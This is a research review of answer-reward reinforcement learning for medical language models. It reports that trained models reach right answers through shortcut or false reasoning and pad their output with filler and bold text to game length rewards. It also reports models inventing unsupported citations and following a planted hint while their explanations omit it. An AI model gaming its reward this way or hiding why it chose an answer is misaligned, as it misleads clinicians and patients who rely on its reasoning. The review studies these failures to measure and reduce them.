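Mathematics problems with integer answers belong near the top of the table because a guessed integer is almost never right. Medical exam questions belong lower down because a policy that can rule out two of the four options reaches 50% accuracy without understanding the case. Accuracy here also means accuracy on training questions, not on patients. Assuming chlamydia after unprotected sex always gives the right answer to the MedQA question, because gonorrhoea isn't among the options, but in a clinic the same assumption would miss every patient with gonorrhoea.

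### The case that answer rewards improve reasoning

The best medical evidence for answer rewards comes from AlphaMed, the model that later did badly on open questions in the tests by Taveekitworachai and colleagues. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, built it to test whether medical reasoning needs worked examples. They started with instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models and skipped SFT on reasoning. Each rollout received a reward of 1 if it ended with the right letter in the required box, and 0 otherwise.

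The table gives accuracy in percent. HuatuoGPT-o1 is a medical model trained in a more elaborate way, first with SFT on reasoning generated by GPT-4o and then with reinforcement learning using a separate reward model.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 56.2 | 13.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 72.6 | 60.4 | 16.8 |
| AlphaMed 8B | 76.2 | 64.5 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4 | 72.5 | 21.3 |
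| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 83.3 | 73.6 | 26.4 |
| AlphaMed 70B | 87.5 | 75.1 | 32.6 |

AlphaMed's lead on MedXpertQA matters most because its training included no questions from that dataset. The model also wrote out numbered steps, although the reward did not require them. The starting model's earlier training may partly explain this.

To study which questions to train on, Liu and colleagues had the 8B starting model attempt each question five times and sorted the questions into six levels by the number of correct attempts. They trained separate models on 1,200 questions from each of three datasets, balanced across the levels. MedQA worked best, followed by MedMCQA and then PubMedQA. PubMedQA consists of yes-or-no questions about research abstracts, and other researchers had generated its training portion automatically. Doubling the number of questions raised average accuracy from 58.96% to 59.88%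 with MedQA and from 57.41% to 58.76% with MedMCQA, but did not help with PubMedQA. The PubMedQA model's reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 20 steps, so most of its groups soon provided no learning signal.

Adding harder training questions steadily improved results on MedXpertQA, but accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA peaked at moderate difficulty and then fell. The final training set had 19,178 questions, including all of MedQA's training questions and a similar number from MedMCQA.

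The sorting also shows that the starting model got all five attempts right or all five wrong on 62.5% of MedQA's training questions. An answer reward scores such attempts identically, so the policy would have learned nothing from many of these questions at the start of training.

A model trained only on the easiest questions, which the starting model had answered correctly five times out of five, beat HuatuoGPT-o1 8B on MedXpertQA. Those questions probably didn't teach it much medicine. The training may have made it better at using what it knew, or at putting its answer in the box. Liu and colleagues suggest that current benchmarks may not capture real progress in reasoning, and note that medical reasoning is hard to grade because one decision can have several valid justifications. Their evidence for better reasoning consists of higher exam scores and some example responses.

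Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the general argument and do try to grade the reasoning. Their theorem is the worked example in algebra. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same chance for incorrect reasoning, p the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a large enough group, the average advantages are

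(1 − p)(α − β) / σ for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β) / σ for incorrect reasoning.

If α is larger than β, correct reasoning becomes more common. *MulFeRL* (2026) proves a related result about answers alone, that GRPO makes rollouts with right answers more likely relative to those with wrong answers to the same prompt. Wen and colleagues' result about reasoning also requires α to exceed β, an assumption they acknowledge can fail. A biased model may reach right answers through wrong reasoning, and training would then reinforce the bias.

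Wen and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics by comparing a 32-billion-parameter base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gets the right answer, and by that measure the base model catches up as K grows. They counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another model that checked each attempt several times. The trained model then kept a clear lead on two sets of hard competition problems, even at K = 1,024. They also read many of the base model's solutions and confirmed that it often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The benefit of training was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and a third, with many physics problems, showed none.

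In the same experiments, nearly all the answers to easy training questions were right after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. When every answer in a group is right, GRPO makes no update that could remove the remaining flaws. *My FAULT* (2026) tries to get a training signal from such groups by having the model diagnose errors in its own attempts at non-medical agent tasks. It penalised errors in 62% of the successful attempts, which the answer reward would have scored as faultless.

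Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model uses its reasoning to reach its answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 puzzle-like tasks. To measure causal faithfulness, they cut the model's reasoning short at successive points and checked whether its answer changed. Accuracy generally rose with training, but the influence of the reasoning on the answer fell in 19 of the 40 tasks. They also deleted any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, gave the rest to another model, and checked whether that model gave the same answer with and without the question. This second measure fell in 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

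Yu and colleagues suspect that the model could solve many of the tasks without reasoning. When they trained it to answer directly, it did about as well as before on the tasks where its reasoning had mattered least. If the model doesn't need to reason, Wen and colleagues' α and β are equal, and the answer reward has no effect on the quality of the reasoning. A little SFT on good reasoning before RL improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them and kept accuracy about the same.

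Neither experiment used medical questions, but together they suggest that answer rewards improve reasoning on questions that are hard to get right without it. Only some four-option exam questions meet that condition.

### CARE: checking whether the reasoning leads to the answer

In *CARE*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude that answer rewards in medicine inevitably reinforce spurious correlations. They define a shortcut as reasoning that isn't logically sufficient to reach the answer, although the model gets it right through associations it learned earlier. Their theorem states that if a shortcut leads to a right answer, training strictly increases its probability. They call this the "Right Answer, Wrong Reason" trap.

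The theorem holds for a single rewarded rollout when the reward is 0 or 1 and the algorithm doesn't subtract an average. The update then makes everything in that rollout more likely, including the shortcut, but shortcuts don't necessarily become more common overall. In the worked example, a plain reward reinforces 45 sound rollouts and 25 shortcuts. Because probabilities must add up to 1, sound reasoning becomes more likely and the shortcut less likely. GRPO, which Zhou and colleagues use as their comparison, also subtracts the group average, which makes the 25 shortcuts that fail less likely. "Inevitably" is therefore true only of shortcuts that are at least as accurate as the alternative reasoning.

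Still, the proposed fix, CARE, doesn't depend on the theorem. For each rollout with the right answer, CARE hides the original question and asks the same model for a diagnosis based only on the reasoning. The new diagnosis must match the original answer. The rollout must also pass a filter that discards text that is either very predictable or very surprising under the policy, compared with its recent output. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if it meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise. CARE also stores the successful rollouts and trains on them again later.

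If the check in the worked example passes all the sound reasoning but only a fifth of the shortcuts that reach the right answer, shortcuts earn a reward 10% of the time instead of 50%. The push towards sound reasoning then doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. CARE would therefore be most useful when a shortcut is nearly as accurate as good reasoning, which is where ordinary answer rewards are weakest.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter medical model. They sampled 500 MedQA questions that both the CARE model and an ordinary GRPO model had answered correctly, and three experts classified the reasoning by majority vote. The experts judged 45.0% of the GRPO model's responses to be shortcuts, so at most 55% were valid, compared with 86.2% for CARE. The models' accuracy on MedQA differed much less, at 75.0% for CARE and 73.8% for ordinary GRPO.

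A test that added irrelevant symptoms to the questions supports the same conclusion, and it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the reasoning. Performance dropped by 15.3% for the ordinary GRPO model, slightly more than the 13.3% drop for the model before reinforcement learning, but by only 3.8% for CARE. This is probably the best evidence here that ordinary answer rewards can make a medical model more dependent on superficial cues.

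It's less clear which part of CARE caused the improvement, because the expert review compared ordinary GRPO with the complete method, which also filters by predictability and reuses old rollouts. Removing only the check on the reasoning lowered average accuracy across three benchmarks from 65.4% to 64.6%. That was the largest loss from removing any one component, but the check is meant to improve reasoning, not accuracy.

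Reasoning that consists only of "The answer is chlamydia" would also pass the check, because CARE doesn't delete the answer from the reasoning first. This behaviour appeared in the Med-RLVR experiment. The filter for predictable text might catch some of these responses, but it compares text with the policy's recent output, so its baseline would shift if they became common. Early in training, the check rejected 48.5% of the rollouts with right answers, and the rate later fell to 15%. The policy may have learned to reason better, or to state its conclusion more clearly before answering. The expert review suggests that its reasoning improved at least somewhat.

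Deleting the answer first, as Yu and colleagues do, would close the simplest version of this loophole, but they delete only exact matches, so a paraphrase would survive. Even deleting every paraphrase wouldn't catch invented evidence. For example, "He has a urethral discharge, white cells in his urine and a negative culture" points strongly to chlamydia, but the model no longer has the record, so it can't detect that the discharge is missing from it.

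### Gazal-R1 and the limits of adding more rewards

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe what went wrong when they trained a larger medical model. They began with SFT on about 140,000 examples of medical reasoning, then used GRPO on multiple-choice questions. Besides rewarding accuracy and format, they wanted to control response length.

A simple penalty for long responses cut their average length from 1,428 tokens to 245 before the average recovered to 465, and some of the shorter responses were badly written or contained apparent hallucinations. Adly and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward that favoured short responses when the answer was right and long ones when it was wrong, hoping the model would reason more about difficult questions. The model began repeating phrases to fill space, so the researchers added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. Later in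 the same stage of training, the model put nearly every word in bold and added meaningless filler for a time, then recovered.

None of these extra rewards depended on whether the reasoning was true. Adly and colleagues saw the model reach the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, which they call false positive verification. They partly blame GRPO and suggest that PPO could do better with a reward model that assessed the reasoning process. But training needs a different reward, because PPO would have the same problem with the same answer reward, and the DeepSeek team showed that GRPO can use process rewards too.

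Reinforcement learning changed the model's exam scores only slightly. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.1% on MedQA, from 77.6% to 79.6% on PubMedQA and from 79.3% to 81.6% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, but it fell from 72.3% to 71.9% on MedMCQA. MedMCQA questions are short, averaging about 13 tokens, and mostly test whether the model knows a fact. Adly and colleagues argue that accuracy fell there because training for detailed explanations interferes with quick recall.

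The explanation doesn't fit their method well. It relies on human preferences for longer answers and on a penalty for drifting from the original model, but their reward used no human preferences and they had switched that penalty off. They also rewarded brevity in right answers. The drop of 0.4 points could easily be chance. AlphaMed, trained with only an answer reward, gained 8.3 points on MedMCQA at the smaller size and 2.6 at the larger one.

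Recall questions raise a simpler concern. If a model already knows that a drug causes a particular side effect, it will probably pick the right option whatever reasoning it writes first. Good and bad reasoning then earn the same reward, as in the table row where the push is zero. Adly and colleagues cite an estimate that about 68% of MedMCQA's questions test recall.

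## What audits of the written reasoning find

Exam scores don't measure whether a model's reasoning improved or worsened during training, so some researchers score the reasoning separately. They check it step by step, or they change the image, the question or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The most detailed medical audit studied a model that learned by imitation (SFT) rather than reinforcement learning. The audit is still relevant to answer rewards because the researchers chose most of the training examples by checking only the final answer.

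### Better answers with more errors in the steps

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, had a large DeepSeek model write two solutions to each of MedQA's training questions and kept those that ended in the right option. When the model couldn't produce enough correct solutions, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Solutions written this way made up 4.3% of the examples. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the solutions, a process called distillation.

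This improved results on the usual measures. Accuracy on MedQA's 1,273 test questions rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one response per question, and from 74.7% to 84.1% with a majority vote over 64 responses. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

The researchers then audited one response per question. A program split each response into steps, and another model, Kimi-K2.6, labeled each step correct, wrong or uncertain. It was given only the question, the answer key and that step, with instructions to ignore tone and fluency. Excluding uncertain steps, it labeled 30.6% of steps wrong before distillation and 50.3% afterwards. For the large model's own solutions to the test questions, the figure was 17.3%.

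A flagged step contains at least one factual error, though the rest of it may be true. On one question, both versions of the small model chose the right option and also discussed the same wrong option. The original version's discussion was correct, but the distilled version confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. Both responses would have received the full reward for a correct answer.

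The distilled model's reasoning had more errors than the original's even when both reached the right answer. On the 784 questions where both models' audited responses chose the right option, the judge flagged 22.1% of the original model's steps and 37.5% of the distilled model's.

Distillation improved the model's answers even though its reasoning contained factual errors. It corrected 159 majority votes and made 40 correct ones wrong. In 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the runner-up, so a modest shift in votes among the four options was enough, and the model could make that shift without getting every medical fact right. Jiang, Peng and colleagues also tested whether the distilled model chose an answer first and justified it afterwards. The probability it gave its eventual answer before writing any reasoning had fallen from 0.75 to 0.64, and it settled on that answer later,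 so the faulty reasoning probably had some influence on the answer.

### Whether to believe the judge

An AI judge might dislike the distilled model's style, or penalise it for considering a diagnosis that the answer key rules out. The researchers tested several such explanations. In the main audit, the share of flagged steps rose by 16.1 percentage points when averaged question by question. On the first 500 questions:

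- Rewriting the original model's steps as prose and the distilled model's as a numbered outline left a gap of 18.6 points.
- Hiding the answer key from the judge left a gap of 14.2 points.
- Splitting the responses by sentence or by a fixed number of words left gaps of 13.4 and 15.2 points.
- Retraining without the solutions written towards a known answer reduced the gap from 16.0 to 11.8 points.

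The last result suggests that explanations written to fit an answer do disproportionate harm, since 4.3% of the examples accounted for about a quarter of the gap.

The audit also found that the error rate in steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. This finding is weaker because, with the answer key hidden, the rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be due to chance.

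Two smaller judge models agreed with each other moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.434, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both found more errors after distillation, but they gave no verdict on more than half the steps. If all those uncertain steps were correct, the increases in errors would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points, so these judges add little evidence that distillation increases errors.

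The best check came from two clinical experts, who labelled the same 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them. After weighting to match the full set, one expert's error rates rose from 22.8% to 35.8% and the other's from 23.7% to 36.6%. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.556), but both found increases of about 13 points, which is probably a better estimate than the AI judge's 20.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other small models. The table gives percentages before and after distillation. The measure of accuracy varies between rows, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

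| Model | Accuracy | Steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 → 84.1 | 30.6 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.9 → 86.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |

Only Mistral-7B's reasoning improved. It started with much less medical ability, so it had more to learn from the solutions. The stronger models seem to have learned to write like an expert without learning all the facts an expert would use.

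Imitation can also work well with better examples. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) trained models on the reasons given in published case reports. The models' diagnoses became more accurate, and their reasoning covered more of the reasons in the reports.

The distillation audit shows that a developer who measured only accuracy and confidence would have called the training a success. It also shows that keeping only solutions with right answers, the same test an answer reward applies, doesn't guarantee that a model will learn sound reasoning. These findings don't show what reinforcement learning does, because there the policy trains on its own responses and may be under less pressure to imitate knowledge it doesn't have.

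### Before and after reinforcement learning

In an ideal audit, physicians would rate the same model's reasoning before and after training that rewards only correct answers. The available studies approximate this design in different ways, and several found that the reasoning improved.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B on five medical benchmarks. GPT-4o split each response into steps and checked each step's factual claim against medical textbooks. The knowledge index is the share of steps that passed. A second measure, information gain, is how much a step reduces a separate model's uncertainty about the right answer, on average.

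Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised the knowledge index from 49.7 to 60.2 and information gain from 0.39 to 0.42. The rise in the knowledge index is the clearest sign in these audits that reinforcement learning can improve the facts in medical reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning raised the index further, to 63.4, but cut information gain to 0.22.

However, when reinforcement learning followed SFT, a common recipe, accuracy improved with little change in either measure of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, while the knowledge index rose only from 63.4 to 64.2 and information gain hardly changed. With a starting model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the same step lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 31.5% and the knowledge index from 56.5 to 54.3.

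SFT improved factual accuracy here, which doesn't necessarily contradict the distillation audit. The base model failed the textbook check on about half its steps, so, like Mistral, it may have had a lot left to learn. The two measures also differ.

Information gain is not a very good measure of reasoning. The paper acknowledges that a false step can raise it by pointing to the right answer. A step that says only "The answer is chlamydia" would probably score very high. The study also relied on GPT-4o's judgement and involved no physicians.

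In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), clinicians scored a small model's explanations before and after training. More explanations improved than got worse on accuracy and completeness, clarity, and organisation. The reward was based on evidence as well as answers, though, so these results don't show whether an answer reward alone would have the same effect. Scores for accuracy and completeness also tended to change with the correctness of the answer. They rose by an average of 2.18 points where training had corrected a wrong answer, and fell where training had introduced one. It's therefore hard to know how much these scores reflected the reasoning itself.

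*ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations. In a blinded comparison of 97 cases, clinicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% and the original in 10.3%. They rated whole consultations, so the result is better evidence of the quality of patient care than of written reasoning.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) used outcome-based training, and a blinded AI judge preferred the trained model's output in 84% of 50 matched pairs. The trained model's reasoning was more detailed, which may have swayed the judge.

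*MedAgent-R1* (2026), by contrast, reports that answer-only reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 5 points while the rate of missing or unsupported citations rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. This is compatible with a better knowledge index, because a model can state more facts correctly and still cite sources that don't support them.

### Taking away or swapping the image

Images allow a more direct test of grounding. If a model can answer a question about a scan without being given the scan, its description of the scan wasn't needed for the answer.

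*OpenMedReason* scores reasoning against a checklist of short questions, which GPT-5-mini writes from a reference explanation. The questions cover three categories: what the image shows, general medical facts, and the inferences that link the two to the answer. The score for each category is the share of expected points that the model mentions, multiplied by the share of those it gets right, and the overall score is the average of the three. An untrained Qwen model mentioned 45.1% of the expected observations about the image and got 76.0% of those right, for a score of 34.3% in that category.

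The researchers then replaced every image with a blank one and retested five models. Accuracy fell by about a quarter, while reasoning scores fell by 30% to 51%. Scores for medical facts fell least, by 19% to 26%, because a model can state facts about pneumonia without an X-ray. The other two categories fell by 32% to 76%.

The *OpenMedReason* model, trained with SFT and then GRPO, still answered 58.9% of the questions correctly with a blank image, compared with 78.5% normally. On those questions, a reward based on the answer would also have rewarded the model's description of an image that wasn't there.

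With the images included, training had raised this model's overall reasoning score from 37.4% to 77.8%. This gain is hard to interpret because it combines the effects of SFT and GRPO, and because the reference explanations came from the same process as much of the training data. The model may have learned which points the checklist would contain. The share of expected points it mentioned rose by 29 to 42 percentage points, a larger increase than in the share it got right.

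In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects the use of images by testing three versions of one model on 400 questions. One version had no medical training, one was trained with reinforcement learning on text questions, and one was trained with reinforcement learning on questions with images. The researchers swapped each image for another from the same dataset and checked whether the answer changed. They also counted responses that described something in the image even though the swap did not change the answer.

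| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed after swap | Described image, answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 48.2% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 50.0% | 40% |
| Trained on images | 58.8% | 39.8% | 43% |

The model trained on images gained about nine correct answers in 400, but about 34 fewer of its answers changed when the image was swapped. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain this loss of sensitivity, because the version trained on text became no less sensitive to images. But when given a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal, the text-trained version wrote that a chest X-ray gives a poor view of the liver, and still described a normal liver.

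Two different X-rays may both show a normal heart, so an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the image, as Zafar and colleagues take it to mean. *Separating Capability from Confidence* avoids this problem by swapping in a real image for which the same question has a different correct answer, though it used these swaps to test the model's confidence, not its reasoning. It also criticises blank images as artificial inputs with no valid alternative answer, so part of the fall in *OpenMedReason*'s test may have occurred because the input was unfamiliar. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) combines blank, scrambled and missing images with similar-looking images that have different answers.

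### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer moves

Yu and colleagues tested causal faithfulness by cutting reasoning short, and Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Position, Not Provenance* by changing what the reasoning said. They had two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, answer radiology questions with written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then altered one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as changing an enlarged heart to a normal one, and recorded the answer the altered text implied. The researchers put the altered reasoning back as though the model had just written it and had the model produce only the answer.

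When researchers altered the models' written reasoning, LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the altered text 73.5% of the time and MedGemma did so 61.6% of the time. Paraphrases that kept every clinical detail changed only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, respectively, so the models were responding to the content. When the researchers instead presented the altered text as outside evidence, the models gave the implied answer 33.3% and 55.9% of the time. Using only this second method would have made it look as if LLaVA-Med mostly ignored its reasoning.

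How often answers followed the altered text also depended on the kind of detail changed. When the altered text was placed as the model's own reasoning, answers followed changes in whether a finding was present 86.0% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma, but followed changes between left and right only 17.2% and 47.4% of the time. There were few left-right cases (29 and 38), but confusing left and right can lead to surgery on the wrong side.

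The high overall rates may overstate how much these models reason. Most of the questions behind these figures were yes-or-no, and LLaVA-Med's explanations averaged 10.7 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the whole explanation is that the heart appears enlarged, changing that detail changes the stated answer, so a model that only copied its last sentence as its answer would pass.

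*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 MedQA questions. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

They deleted findings from the question, and the model could then write new reasoning, although they describe this as removing reasoning steps. The test therefore shows whether a quoted finding was necessary, and exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In their example, they blanked out a baby's "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo make a similar objection in their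 review of rubrics.

In Afolabi and colleagues' study, deletions slightly lowered ChatGPT-5's overall accuracy, from 92% to 90%. On the eight questions it initially got wrong, 31% of deletions produced the right answer, while on the 92 it initially got right, 5% produced a wrong one. Accuracy fell because there were so many more questions in the second group. The paper's claim that deletions helped more often than they harmed is therefore true only of the rates.

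In their other, more convincing experiment, they added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, though without the hint they answered about 90% of the questions correctly. An automatic check found no mention of the hint in ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations, and found one in 51% of Claude's. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned it. An explanation that gives only medical reasons hides why the model chose the answer, even if following an explicit hint is unsurprising.

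Patients may not be able to spot weak answers. In the same study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and Gemini lowest. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and found Gemini easiest to understand.

### Which properties the audits measured

The table matches the main audits to the five properties of good reasoning. None of them measured guideline adherence.

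| Audit | What it checked | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Peng and colleagues | Whether each step contained a factual error | Factual accuracy |
| *Knowledge or Reasoning?* | Whether each step agreed with textbooks | Factual accuracy |
| *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* | Clinicians' scores for explanations | Factual accuracy and completeness, in one score |
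| *MedCaseReasoning* | Whether the reasoning covered the reasons in case reports | Completeness |
| *OpenMedReason* | Whether expected points were present and right, with and without the image | Completeness, factual accuracy and, indirectly, grounding |
| *MedAgent-R1* | Whether cited sources supported the claims | Grounding |
| Zafar and colleagues | Whether the answer changed with the image | Grounding, indirectly, since no one compared each claim with the image |
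| Bhowal and colleagues | Whether the answer followed altered reasoning | Causal faithfulness |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Whether quoted findings and hints affected the answer | Causal faithfulness, indirectly |

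## Rewarding claims that are supported by cited evidence

Many medical models now search guidelines, drug labels or research abstracts before they answer. The model writes a query, a program runs the search and inserts the results into the text, and the model then searches again or answers. If the model has to cite a passage for each claim, the reward can depend on whether the passage supports the claim.

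Search also creates a new shortcut. The policy controls both the queries and the claims, so it can answer from memory, run a perfunctory search and attach whatever passage looks relevant. An answer reward gives this full credit. *MedAgent-R1*, where answer-only training nearly doubled the rate of missing or unsupported citations, includes an example of this.

Two agents are asked which treatment a 62-year-old man should start for newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, given that he had a heart attack two years ago. The first, trained only on answers, retrieves one guideline and correctly recommends metformin with empagliflozin. It adds, without a citation, that drugs like empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a large trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who believed the larger figure might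 monitor the patient less closely. The second agent, trained to support its claims, runs three searches, finds the trial and describes the 38% correctly.

### When an answer reward encourages searching

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, worked out when GRPO encourages an agent to find evidence. Suppose a group has n rollouts and a share p of them retrieved a passage containing the answer. Let Δ be the accuracy of those rollouts minus the accuracy of the rest, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantages of the rollouts that found the evidence then add up to

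n × p × (1 − p) × Δ / σ

The algebra is the same as in Wen and colleagues' result about correct reasoning, with "found the evidence" in place of "reasoned correctly". Suppose four of eight rollouts find the passage and three of those four are right. If two of the other four are right, the advantages of the rollouts that found the passage sum to about +1.03. If three of the other four are right from memory, the sum is zero, and the answer reward has no net effect in favor of finding evidence. Medical exam questions are prone to this because models can already answer many of them from memory.

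Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter agent on general-knowledge questions. Answer-only training raised its accuracy on all seven test sets. The average share of correct answers backed by retrieved text also rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, although the share fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on one set of only 125 questions. This average share also rose for a 30-billion-parameter model. So by this measure, answer rewards don't always weaken the link between answers and evidence. However, the measure only checks whether the retrieved text contains the answer.

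### Three versions of one medical agent

*MedAgent-R1* first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 38,000 examples written by larger models. It kept only examples with correct answers and reasonably well-supported claims. It then trained this model further with GRPO in two ways, once with an answer reward and once with a "gated" reward that rewards a correct answer only if the evidence supports every claim.

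The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check each claim in the models' evidence summaries for 800 questions. They counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if none of its cited passages supported it. This label is a little too strong, since an uncited claim can be true. They also measured completeness by comparing the claims with a list that physicians had written for each question.

| Measure | Imitation (SFT) | Answer reward only | Gated reward |
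|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on four medical datasets | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Fabricated claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Completeness (0–100) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Combined quality score (0–5) | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Medical correctness (0–5) | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Factual support (0–5) | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Safety in consultations (0–100) | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

Answer-only training raised the combined score, which averages five ratings by GPT-5.5. Ratings for correctness, relevance and internal consistency rose, but those for factual support and restraint in making claims fell. A developer who tracked only the average would have seen an improvement and missed the two declines.

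Two physicians also judged 300 cited claims and found 29.9% of the answer-only model's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the gated model's. The close match with the automated figures is suspicious because the researchers had oversampled claims that GPT-5.5 flagged. They therefore treat the check as evidence of the direction and rough size of the gap, which seems right. The physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of claims. Most disagreements involved small medical inferences, which the physicians accepted more often than GPT-5.5 did. For example, a source advises against a drug when a measure of kidney function is below 30, and the claim is that a patient at 72 needs no dose adjustment.

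The safety scores come from 1,000 consultations in HealthBench, a collection of patient conversations with scoring criteria from physicians. Answer-only training raised accuracy on these consultations by 9.5 points but safety by only 0.8, a gain that could be due to chance. The gated reward then raised safety by another 13.2 points. This is encouraging, but the researchers replaced HealthBench's official scoring with their own, and the five-part rubric they cite for their scoring has no item on safety, so it's hard to know exactly what the safety score measures.

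### How the gate works

The gated reward has four parts:

R = accuracy × gate + 0.2 × validity + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × search use

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Validity is the share of searches that returned relevant text. Search use is the share of the eight allowed searches that the policy used. It discourages the policy from retrieving a lot of text and citing many passages for each claim.

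Support is scored by an entailment checker, a smaller model that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. It compares each claim in the evidence summary with the passages cited for that claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, support is the average score and the gate is 1. If any claim scores 0.7 or lower or lacks a citation, support is −0.5 for the whole response and the gate is 0, even if all the other claims are well supported.

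The table shows the rewards when every search returns relevant text, the policy uses four of its eight searches, and supported responses have an average support of 0.9.

| Response | Accuracy × gate | Validity | Support | Search use | Total | Total without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, supported | 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Wrong, supported | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
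| Right, unsupported | 0 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, unsupported | 0 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

If these four responses formed a GRPO group, adding the gate would change the advantage of the right but unsupported response from +0.25 to −0.86, and that of the wrong but supported response from −0.25 to +0.14. So the gate can slightly reinforce a wrong answer with accurate citations. That may be an acceptable tradeoff, since a doctor can at least check the citations, but a policy can earn a decent reward on a hard question by summarising its sources accurately and then guessing.

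The researchers looked for several ways the gated model might have gamed the checker. It didn't become vaguer (it used 2.3 medical terms per sentence, against 2.1 for the answer-only model), and it copied from its sources only slightly more than the SFT model did. However, the reward and the fabrication rate cover only the evidence summary, so neither would detect an invented statistic in the final answer.

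When the gate was removed from the reward, 12.8% of claims were fabricated, and the figure rose to 28.5% when the support term was removed too. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the full system's in both cases. The support term therefore reduced fabrication by more percentage points than the gate did, although the gate still cut the remaining fabrication by more than half.

In another test, with the gate on but the weight on support reduced from 0.5 to 0.1, completeness was only 65.3, about the same as after SFT. This result also suggests that a simple gate is not enough to eliminate the problem, contrary to the researchers' remark. Raising the weight to 1.0 increased completeness to 86.2, but the model hedged more and its accuracy fell by about a point.

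A gate can also open gradually. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, trained an agent that orders tests in simulated rare-disease cases. When a case includes images, they multiply the credit for a correct diagnosis by

0.10 + 0.90 × √c

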